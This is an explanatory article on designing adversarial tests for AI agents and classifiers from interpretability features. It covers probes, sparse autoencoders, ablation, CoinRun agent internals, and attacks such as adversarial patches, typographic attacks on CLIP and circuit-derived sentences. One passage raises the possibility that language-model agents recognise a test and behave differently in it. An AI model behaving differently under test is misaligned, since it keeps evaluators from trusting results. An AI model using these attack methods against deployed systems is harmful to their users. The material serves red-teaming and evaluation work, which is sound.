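# Designing adversarial tests for AI agents from their internal features

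## What an internal feature is and how a test is built from one

An adversarial test of an AI agent is a situation that a tester builds or picks because the agent is likely to fail in it. Testers can find such situations by trying many and keeping the ones where the agent fails. They can also look inside the agent's neural network, learn what it responds to, and work out where the agent is likely to fail. The tools for this second approach come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute internally. A feature-guided test is an input or environment that someone builds because they predict, from an internal feature, that the agent will fail there.

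### Agents, environments and brittleness

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In a simple platform game, for example, the agent controls a figure that starts at the left edge of a level, runs right, jumps over saws and pits, and wins by touching a coin at the far end. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which here is the level with its walls, saws and rules of motion. At each moment the agent receives a picture of the screen and passes it to its policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. The policy is a neural network that usually outputs a probability for each available move, such as 70 per cent for jumping and 20 per cent for running right.

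Many game-playing agents also have a value function, an estimate of the future reward expected from a given state:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the coin is the only reward and is worth 1, then $V$ is roughly the estimated chance of finishing the level, reduced according to how long that will take. When $V$ rises sharply from one frame to the next, something in the new frame has raised the network's estimate, and a researcher can look for what it was.

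Brittleness is failure under a change that a competent agent should handle. An agent is brittle if it repeatedly clears levels with a grey backdrop but runs into the first saw when the backdrop is green. Falling into a pit wider than the agent's longest jump is not brittleness, because no player could cross it. The distinction is often less clear, so a tester who reports brittleness should give some argument that the level was fair. The simplest is that the same agent completes a nearly identical level.

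The same terms apply to agents that run on large language models. A web agent observes the text of a page, its policy is a language model that writes the next click or tool call, and its environment is the website. For a customer-service agent, the environment may be a simulated conversation. Language-model agents often have no value function, so a tester has to read the model's activations instead.

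### What counts as a feature

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Each number is the output of one neuron. In networks that process images, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. A direction is a weighted combination of activations. A feature is a neuron, channel or direction that responds to an identifiable property of the input, and a detector is a feature named after what activates it. For example, a coin detector has a high activation when a coin is on the screen.

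Some definitions are stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature both predict a concept and causally influence how the model expresses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and allows that some may match no human concept. A tester can see within minutes that a channel responds to coins, but needs experiments to establish that the channel affects what the agent does. A tester also cannot build a test from a feature that nobody can describe.

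### Finding a detector

The oldest method is to look at the examples that most strongly activate a neuron or channel. A researcher runs a few thousand observations through the network, sorts them by that activation, and inspects the top of the list. If nearly every observation there contains a coin, the channel is probably a coin detector. But a channel that also fires on some yellow shape will appear to detect only coins if none of the observations contain that shape.

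Attribution calculates how much each input region or internal feature contributed to an output. A simple version multiplies a feature's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. For the game-playing agent's value function, one would expect coins to get positive scores and saws negative ones. Unlike the sorted examples, attribution indicates whether a feature's response matters to the output. Barez and colleagues advise caution, because different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and some give nearly the same results when the network's parameters change.

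A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. With $h$ for the activations at some layer, a linear probe is

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from labelled examples (frames with a coin, frames without) and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for instance a probability. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses this design on language models that call external tools. It fits one probe for each kind of tool-use failure, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, so that a handful of neurons is enough to raise the alarm. What a probe cannot show is use. The property may sit in the activations as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer ever reads, and a probe will find it all the same.

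Probes also find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ holds the strength of each one, which a second part of the SAE computes from $h$. The first term punishes a poor copy of the activations. The second punishes the use of many features at once, so on any given input nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. The researcher then goes back to strongest-activating examples to find out what each feature stands for.

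Researchers train SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. SAEs are meant to separate these combinations into individual features.

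It does so imperfectly. A feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short", because a narrower feature for that one word activates instead. If researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. Agents pose a further problem, because an off-the-shelf SAE may not reveal their weak points. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines hallucinated page elements in a web agent, using an SAE with 131,072 features trained on ordinary text. The researchers compared feature activations between hallucinated and valid cases, at the layer where interventions had the most effect. Of the ten features with the largest differences, most were unrelated to the error. The study covered only one model and one SAE.

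Several papers in 2026 addressed whether language models need the dictionary at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's multilayer perceptrons (the blocks that transform each word's representation separately) are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the apparent tangle came from flawed architectures and weak tools. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two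 unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how the number of neurons needed changes with model size. Across 23 open models, with the same 2.9 per cent allowance, larger models needed more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Single neurons therefore look like a reasonable, low-resource starting point for a tester, but the number that might be behind any one action probably grows with model size.

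### Ablation and steering

Everything so far yields a correlation between a feature and a property of the input. To see whether the feature does anything, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes a feature from the activations. For a feature with direction $w$, the usual method subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and lets the rest of the network run on what remains:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

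Steering instead adds a feature, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the platform game, ablating the coin detector should make the agent run past coins or hesitate near them. Steering with it at a spot that has no coin should draw the agent there.

Neither result is fully conclusive. Behaviour may stay the same after ablation because the network holds the same information elsewhere, and it may change after steering because the push moved several features at once. Still, the tools are easy to obtain. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, with no further training, and steered models about as well as trained methods did. The same kind of neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse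 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From a detector to a test

A feature-guided test takes five steps. The agent below is invented, but researchers once found a similar momentary error in a real agent trained on the game CoinRun.

1. **Find a detector.** The tester sorts frames by activation and finds a channel whose top examples nearly all show coins. Attribution agrees that the estimated value rises when the channel fires. A little further down the list are some frames with no coin in them. In each, a curved yellow stroke in the background happens to touch a wall.

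2. **State what should fool it.** Before building anything, the tester writes down a prediction: a yellow curve beside a wall will fire the channel, and the agent will head for the curve as it would for a coin. The prediction covers the cue and the behaviour, so it can turn out wrong on either.

3. **Build the input or environment.** The tester designs levels that fork. The upper path ends at a wall with a yellow curve painted next to it, in view from the fork. The lower path leads to the real coin, and the clock leaves no time to try both. The tester makes 200 of these with varied layouts and confirms that the channel fires on the curve.

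4. **Run the agent.** The tester records which path the agent takes, whether it gets the coin, and how strongly the channel fires at the fork. Say the agent misses the coin in 61 levels out of 200.

5. **Compare with a control that lacks the cue.** The tester runs the same 200 levels with the curve painted out. If the agent now misses the coin in 3 of them, the curve has added 29 percentage points to the failure rate. If it misses in 58, the forks are simply hard and the curve has little to do with it.

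Each step can fail separately, and it helps to know which one did. If the channel doesn't activate in step 3, the tester has misunderstood what it detects. If it activates and the agent takes the lower path anyway, the detector has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't change the agent's choice. Even the clear result, 61 against 3, shows only that the curve causes the failure. The curve might act through some part of the network other than the coin channel, and ruling that out takes an ablation or a further control.

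The procedure is the same for text, except that in step 3 the tester writes a passage that should activate the feature, rather than painting a curve into an image. *SAEExplainer* (2026) automates this step by giving a language model only a feature's description and telling it to write varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly. Tigges and colleagues also wrote text from descriptions of neurons, and it activated those neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is only part of the work, because the tester still has to get from a sentence that activates a neuron to a website or conversation in which an agent fails.

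### Changing pixels, levels or weights

The tester in the example changed the level, but there were two other options. One was to leave the level alone and alter the picture that reaches the network. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies small perturbations of an agent's input that make it err, how they are spread across the space of possible inputs, and how training and network design affect them. Perturbations can also be large and meaningful. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) tests image classifiers by altering recognisable features of an object or image, then uses what this reveals to design attacks that paste one natural picture into another.

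A change to the environment persists as the agent moves, whereas a doctored frame affects only one decision unless the next frame is doctored too. The agent sees a painted curve, for example, from every angle of approach and for as long as it stays in view. *SADA* (2018) expresses the next state as $s_{t+1} = E_\mu(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $\mu$ is a list of meaningful settings of the environment. In the coin game these might be the width of the pits and the colour of the backdrop. The goal is to learn the whole distribution of settings under which the agent's performance falls below a threshold, which the paper calls the fooling distribution.

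The remaining option is to change the network's weights. A researcher could permanently remove the coin channel and watch the agent fail on ordinary levels. This would be excellent evidence that the agent relies on the channel, but it would not test a situation the agent could meet in use, because no level, website or customer can change a finished agent's weights. Altered pixels and altered environments can both occur in use, either by accident (dirt on a camera, an odd page layout) or because an attacker arranges them. Testing for a trojan does not require changing the weights either. A trojan is a flaw that someone deliberately trains into a model so that a known trigger causes a known wrong output. The tampering is over before the test begins, and the tester searches for the trigger among ordinary inputs.

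### The rival methods and the three positions

Random search draws test cases from a fixed distribution and keeps those on which the agent fails. Gradient-based search uses the network's derivatives to change an input step by step in the direction expected to worsen the outcome. Learned adversarial search trains a second agent, called an adversarial policy, to use legal actions in a shared environment to make the tested agent fail.

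Random search and a trained opponent can work with black-box access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Methods that use gradients or features ordinarily require white-box access, where the tester can also see the weights and activations. Optimisation can also look for states other than outright failures. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) trains a generator of game screens, then searches it for states in which, for example, a driving agent rates braking hard as its only option or predicts an exceptionally low score. The paper applies this method to 50 Atari games and a driving simulator.

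Researchers divide over how understanding and search should fit together.

- Understanding first: testers should build their tests from detectors that they already understand.
- Search first: search finds failures better, and understanding should come afterwards, as an explanation of what the search turned up.
- Search with a view inside: the search should itself read the agent's internal state and use it as a guide.

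Some work supports each approach. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects cases in which explanations of a policy helped to defeat it, including attacks that cut an agent's reward substantially by targeting just 10 per cent of its time steps. This supports the understanding-first approach only loosely, because knowing when to attack takes less understanding than knowing what the network detects. For the search-first approach, *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran language-model agents through 347 generated environments, collected 1,244 explained failures and condensed them into 536 descriptions, such as an agent that keeps planning a call and never makes it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to use the agent's activations in the search. A detector that read activations ranked a failed run above a successful one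 about 79 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, and did better than detectors that read the text or structure of the run. Part of that result was due to run length. After controlling for length, the figure fell to 68 per cent, compared with 54 for a text-based detector.

The positions differ on four questions. The first is whether testers can build realistic inputs that trigger a chosen feature, which is easy for a yellow curve but much harder for a feature that tracks, say, an agent's uncertainty about its instructions. The second is whether the feature causes the failure or merely accompanies it. The third is whether spending a week reading channels is a better use of time than having a computer play a million random levels overnight. The fourth, which applies mainly to language-model agents, is whether they recognise an artificial environment as a test and behave differently in it.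 If they do, neither a pass nor a failure reliably shows how they behave in use.

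## The case for building tests from understood detectors in image and text models

Researchers who favor building tests from understood detectors argue that a test set covers only the situations somebody thought to collect, while many failures in use come from other situations. Knowing what a detector responds to is supposed to help testers find the failures that test sets miss. If a feature responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and the inside of a shark's mouth, a tester can predict how the model will err when a baseball appears next to a whale, even if nobody has photographed that scene. The tester also has an idea of why the mistake happens, which a list of failures doesn't provide.

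The cause of a model's error affects how to fix it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, found that a picture of a cat could make an image classifier label an envelope as a carton. They attributed this to bias in the dataset, presumably because cats often sit in boxes. They also found that black and white birds could produce the label "killer whale", which they attributed to the way the network represents images. More varied photographs of cartons might fix the first error, but the fix for the second is less obvious.

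Some of the same researchers have pointed out a gap in this argument. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that most interpretability methods themselves depend on a dataset, so they can only describe how a model responds to features that the dataset contains. But most of the demonstrations below only need the dataset to contain each feature separately. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of them use, has plenty of baseballs and plenty of sharks but lacks images that combine them, and the detector connects the two.

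### Pasting in what the detector predicts

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million images through InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce roughly those activations and used attribution to work out which labels the average supported. The features in the resulting activation atlas are common combinations of neurons, since single neurons rarely act alone.

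To look for mistakes, the researchers compared pairs of similar labels. One feature that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detector to pick out air tanks. Similarly, the feature for baseball stitching favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale". When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Pasting noodles next to a frying pan was less effective at changing the label to "wok", which fits the atlas, where the noodle features lay closer to the midpoint between the two labels.

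Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two images out of five, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. As a control, they pasted in random noise to check that the patch wasn't just covering up the whale. An unrelated object, such as a teapot, would have been a stricter control, though a teapot seems unlikely to produce this particular label. They acknowledged that some comparisons yielded no usable patch, that they had tried only one model, and that patches made by optimisation worked far more reliably. They defended their method on the grounds that the atlas had revealed these failures before anyone knew to look for them.

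The atlas still relied on a person to look at a picture and decide what it showed. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced that judgement with a score. Their program describes each neuron with a logical formula made of labelled concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and rates the formula by how well it overlaps with the neuron's responses:

$$\text{IoU}(N, L) = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

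Here $N$ is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent, and $L$ is the set of pixels that fit the formula. A perfect description scores 1. The program starts with single concepts and adds one at a time, keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

Mu and Andreas applied this to a network that classifies scenes. A neuron that fires for water that isn't blue helped produce the label "swimming hole", so they recoloured the water in a picture of one. The label changed to "grotto", and the same thing happened in several other networks trained on the same photographs. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" and also fired for ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. They attributed the first result to a bias in the training data, which all the networks would pick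 up, and the second to a quirk of one network. According to the understanding-first position, understanding a detector should let us make this kind of distinction. However, Mu and Andreas made the examples by hand and did not report a success rate over many images or a comparison with random patches.

They understood these neurons only partly, though. The average score was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, so even the longer descriptions overlapped with the neurons' strongest responses by only about a tenth. Of the 128 random neurons they inspected, 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated things. Later work raised further doubts. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, pointed out that the method describes only a neuron's highest activations, and extended it to lower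 ranges. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to compute a formula that is guaranteed to be the best. Where concepts overlap, the older search had missed the best formula for 10 to 40 per cent of explanations.

None of this invalidates the igloo result, since a rough description can be good enough for a successful attack. But an attack built from a formula may fail because the formula is inaccurate, so the tester shouldn't conclude from the failure that the network is sound.

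### Written words in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in almost any visual form. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another, which OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". This suggests an unusually simple attack, since writing the right word on a picture may make CLIP respond to the word instead of the object.

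To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, changing 7 to 8.5 per cent of the pixels. They counted a success when the model's top label changed to the intended one.

| Text on the image | Intended label | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
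| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Not all of these high rates are evidence that reading neurons helps. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. They found "shark" by brute force, trying short ImageNet class names one after another, and the same search gave them working attacks for rifle, pizza, radio, iPod and library. Those six attacks required knowing only that CLIP responds to written words. Reading neurons did add candidates, such as "meow" and "$$$", that a search through class names would never have proposed. The figures don't include a control with an unrelated word in the same eight places.

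Photographs of handwritten labels often work as well as printed text, so an attacker needs only a pen. Research on this attack has continued longer than on any other in this section. Other researchers have since collected test sets of real-world examples, extended the attack to models that answer questions about pictures, and traced it to particular layers of CLIP in order to defend against it. The attack gets noticeably weaker when the labels CLIP has to choose from are better worded. Some of the apparent confusion between an apple and an iPod may arise because CLIP was never offered the label "an apple with a note on it".

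### Automating the search for a patch

Looking through an atlas or a list of neurons is slow, and it depends on what catches the researcher's eye. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* hands most of this work to an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Ordinary adversarial patches, which an optimiser builds pixel by pixel, tend to look like coloured noise. Here the optimiser changes the generator's internal activations instead, so that the patch comes out with recognisable shapes in it. It looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

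$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{attack}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ pastes the generated patch into a photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, $C$ is the classifier under attack, and $y$ is the wrong label that the tester wants. The first term is small when the classifier outputs $y$. The second discourages noisy textures. Optional extra terms reward a patch for looking realistic and for resembling some definite object other than $y$. Because the photograph, location and transformation keep changing, the patch can't exploit the details of any one picture.

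A person then looks at the patches and guesses what they have in common. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies shared coloured balls. The researchers reasoned that a traffic light has a similar pattern, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" at 55 per cent confidence to "fly" at 97 per cent. Testing with a photograph of a traffic light is useful because a synthetic patch might work through a hidden pattern that nobody notices, and the photograph is unlikely to contain the same one.

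The synthetic patches were strong. Ten of them, printed and photographed beside nine household objects, still gave the intended label an average confidence of 0.31. In a separate digital test, real pictures of the target class, shrunk to patch size, averaged 0.0024. The evidence for the natural patches is thinner. For each of four kinds of attack, the paper shows the six photographs out of 50 on which the patch most raised confidence in the wrong label. The paper also describes an attempt to make Indian elephants look like African ones using a method modelled on the atlas, with no sign that the method helped. Pictures of what activates the "African elephant" output are of little use when an Indian elephant already has most of the same features. The optimised patches, by contrast, take the starting image into account.

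This method also falls between the positions. A gradient search finds the failure, and a person describes it only afterwards. But the method stays close to the understanding-first position because, in the last step, the person has to use that description to predict a new failure with a natural object.

SNAFUE, which stands for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings, removes the person from the middle of this process. Casper and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

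1. Train 30 synthetic patches for a given pair of labels, with the image generator, and keep the ten that fool the classifier best.
2. Run those ten and 265,457 natural images through the classifier under attack, and record the activations in the last layer before the output. These lists of activations are the embeddings.
3. Compare every natural image with every synthetic patch by the cosine of the angle between their activations. Successful synthetic patches count for more, and activations that vary widely from one synthetic patch to another count for less.
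4. Take the 300 closest natural images, leaving out any for which the classifier already ranks the target label among its top ten.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that most increase confidence in the target label.

The third step uses the classifier's internal state. Two images count as similar if they produce similar activations, regardless of how they look to a person. Comparing activations also takes little compute, because the natural images need to go through the network only once for all attacks. Most of the compute goes to training the synthetic patches, and runs with as few as four of them did about as well as runs with 64.

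SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that its designers knew of, including three from the activation atlas. They then ran it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, pairing each with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9 per cent) produced the intended label at least half the time. As a control, they cut patches from the middle of real pictures of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4 per cent succeeded.

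The comparison with the control makes SNAFUE's result look worse than it is, because the control patches show the actual target (a piece of real carton for the label "carton"), while SNAFUE tries to exclude such images. Doing two-thirds as well without showing the target is respectable. But the control doesn't show whether the activations helped. To find out, one would want to put 300 randomly chosen natural images through the same screening and count how many pass.

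The method mostly failed when the classes were unrelated. The researchers had in mind self-driving cars that overlook pedestrians, so they tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects. Only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the images, although the synthetic patches usually did. Some successes elsewhere were less interesting. For example, some patches turned hippopotamuses into Indian elephants because they were pictures of African elephants, which the filter had missed. In other cases the ten winning images had no obvious feature in common, or shared so many that nobody could tell which mattered. For two breeds of dog, the patches shared brown fur, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. So a person still has to interpret the results, and sometimes can't. Both methods did well on a later benchmark that asked people to identify implanted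 trojans.

### A comparison with random neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports something close to the missing comparison. Neurons in CLIP have little direct effect on the output, and when one is ablated, others compensate. The paper therefore measures only the effect that reaches the output through later attention heads, which move information between regions of an image. For each neuron, this effect lies roughly along a single direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so a program can describe it as a short weighted sum of words. The words for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet".

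To make CLIP confuse two classes, the method gives every word $j$ a score:

$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{j,n}\, \langle v, r_n \rangle$$

Here $r_n$ is the direction of neuron $n$, $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in its description, and $v$ is the difference between CLIP's representations of the two class names. The sum runs over the 100 neurons most important for telling the classes apart. A word with a high score should push CLIP towards the wrong class, even if it has nothing to do with that class. A language model then writes scenes that combine the top-scoring words with the correct object, and an image generator draws them. The researchers discard images that show the wrong object or lack the right one.

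They compared this with three alternatives: using 100 random neurons, using the same procedure with each neuron's total effect, and choosing the words whose CLIP text representations are closest to $v$, without using any neurons. Each figure is the number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

| Object shown and wrong label | Random neurons | Total effect | Similar words | Effect through attention |
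|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The choice of neurons matters, and so does how their effects are measured. For birds and frogs, the advantage over similar words is within the variation between runs, but for dogs and deer it is large. This is the best support in image models for the claim that reading the right features helps a tester. The success rates are low, however, with at most 8 out of 100 images fooling the model in four of the five tasks. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that the attack needs no optimisation and little computing power, so a tester could make many images and keep the few that work. They did not compare it with a gradient-based attack.

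### Sentences built from neurons and circuits

In text, Mu and Andreas used the same formulas on a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and pushed the network towards "contradiction". They took a pair in which the first sentence describes women preparing a meal and the second says that the ladies are cooking, and changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer was then "neither", because someone else might be cooking too, but the network answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women at a table had the same effect, because of a neuron for couch-related words.

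They also found that the scene classifier was more accurate when an easily described neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31), while the sentence network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting a few words, so a neuron that a short formula describes well is probably a shortcut. For this kind of task, the neurons that are easiest to understand may be the best ones for a tester to attack. As with the igloo, though, the published attacks are a handful of examples with no overall success rate.

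Other researchers have started from circuits, groups of network components that together carry out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The circuit works largely by detecting that John has appeared twice and suppressing the repeated name. This suggests that the model should make more mistakes if Mary also appears twice, so the researchers added a sentence about her. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John.

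This experiment is small but well designed. The prediction follows from the mechanism, the sentences are ordinary English, and the control differs only in the name. It is hard to explain why an extra mention of Mary would hurt performance and an extra mention of John would not, unless the account of the circuit is at least roughly right.

García-Carrasco and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They located the circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts three-letter acronyms, generated adversarial examples for that task, and then used the circuit to work out which components were responsible for the errors. Because they found the failures before explaining them, the study supports using circuits to diagnose a weakness more than to predict one.

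### Selected successes on old models

A sceptic could reasonably call this evidence a collection of good anecdotes about networks that nobody uses any more. The earliest work is open to the criticism that its examples were selected. Nobody knows how many neurons Mu and Andreas considered before they chose the igloo example, and Carter and colleagues chose their comparisons because they looked promising. Where researchers did count failures, success rates were much lower, at 6.9 per cent of patches for similar classes and almost none for dissimilar ones. It would be wrong to expect a described detector to usually yield a working attack. The comparisons with random neurons and with the extra sentence about John support the weaker claim that, in at least some cases, the right description works much better than a blind guess.

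The objection that these models are old is harder to answer. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Typographic attacks have also worked on newer systems, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the baseball, igloo or extra-name attacks on a current model in 2025 or 2026. The most directly relevant work from those years, by La Rosa and Gilpin, improves the descriptions but does not change the attacks. Newer models may well have fewer crude shortcuts like the "nobody" one, but they may also have subtler ones, which would be harder to describe and therefore harder to test.

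Another difference from agents is that a classifier, even a newer one, gets one image and gives one answer, so any wrong label is a failure. An agent that mistakes a painted curve for a coin gets another frame a moment later and may correct itself before the mistake affects its performance.

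## Reading game-playing agents to find the levels that defeat them

The painted-curve example is based on a real agent that recovered in the same way. In 2020, interpretability researchers trained that agent to play CoinRun and studied how its network worked.

Researchers have also studied the internals of an agent that searches mazes for cheese and one that pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The strongest support for the understanding-first position would come from using an agent's internal features to design a level that the agent then failed. Explaining a known failure is weaker evidence, because fitting an explanation to a failure is easier than predicting one.

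### CoinRun: coins, saws and enemies

The CoinRun agent sees one 64-by-64-pixel picture at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. The game paints two small squares in the top left corner, and their shades show how fast the agent is moving. Five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, feed into layers that produce ten outputs. Nine are for the possible actions, and one is for the value function, which here is roughly the estimated chance of finishing the level. After about two billion training steps on randomly generated levels, the agent failed about one level in 200.

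The researchers concentrated on the third convolutional layer, because its features matched objects in the game. They measured how much each activation there contributed to the value with a method called integrated gradients. The simple attribution described earlier uses the derivative at the activation's current strength. But the derivative may change as the activation grows, so integrated gradients averages it all the way up from zero:

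$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $A(x)$ is the layer's activations on picture $x$, $F$ is the part of the network that turns those activations into a value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scores add up to the difference between the value of this picture and the value the network would give if all the layer's activations were zero.

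The layer has 32 channels at every position, which is too many to follow through a game. The researchers therefore computed attributions for a few thousand frames and put them in a table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table $M$ by the product $WH$ of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Each row of $H$ is a weighted combination of channels, and most consist almost entirely of one channel. The researchers could name the combinations by looking at the patches of screen that activated each one most strongly: buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right.

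The names given to these features are approximate. A coin-detecting direction, found by factorising the activations, also responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner, which shows that the agent is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in that part of the screen, so the network can use one feature for both without ambiguity.

### Two false detections

The researchers found the network's mistakes by searching recorded games for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted, rather than by starting from the network's detectors. Only then did they use attribution to see why. At one such moment, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and the network mistook it for a coin. At another, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent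 because the network mistook the agent, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the drop came from the agent's own figure.

Neither error lasted long enough to affect behaviour. Also, a trained agent of this kind chooses its moves from the policy outputs and no longer needs the value. The two share most of the network, so a false coin could affect both, but a jump in the value doesn't show that the policy changed too. Testing that would require levels with many such curves beside walls, as in the invented example, and the study did not build them.

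The researchers also examined some levels that the agent lost. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and by the time the saw reappeared the agent could no longer avoid it. In another, the platform on which it meant to land dropped out of view. Both failures make sense for a network with no memory, and they suggest an obvious way to make levels harder, which is to put enemies in front of saws. But these were hand-picked examples of known failures, and an attentive person watching the replay might have had the same idea.

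### Blinding the agent

To check their labels, the researchers permanently removed single features. They built the ablation projection described earlier into the weights of the next layer, so that the network could no longer use the feature's direction. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the levels lost to each hazard.

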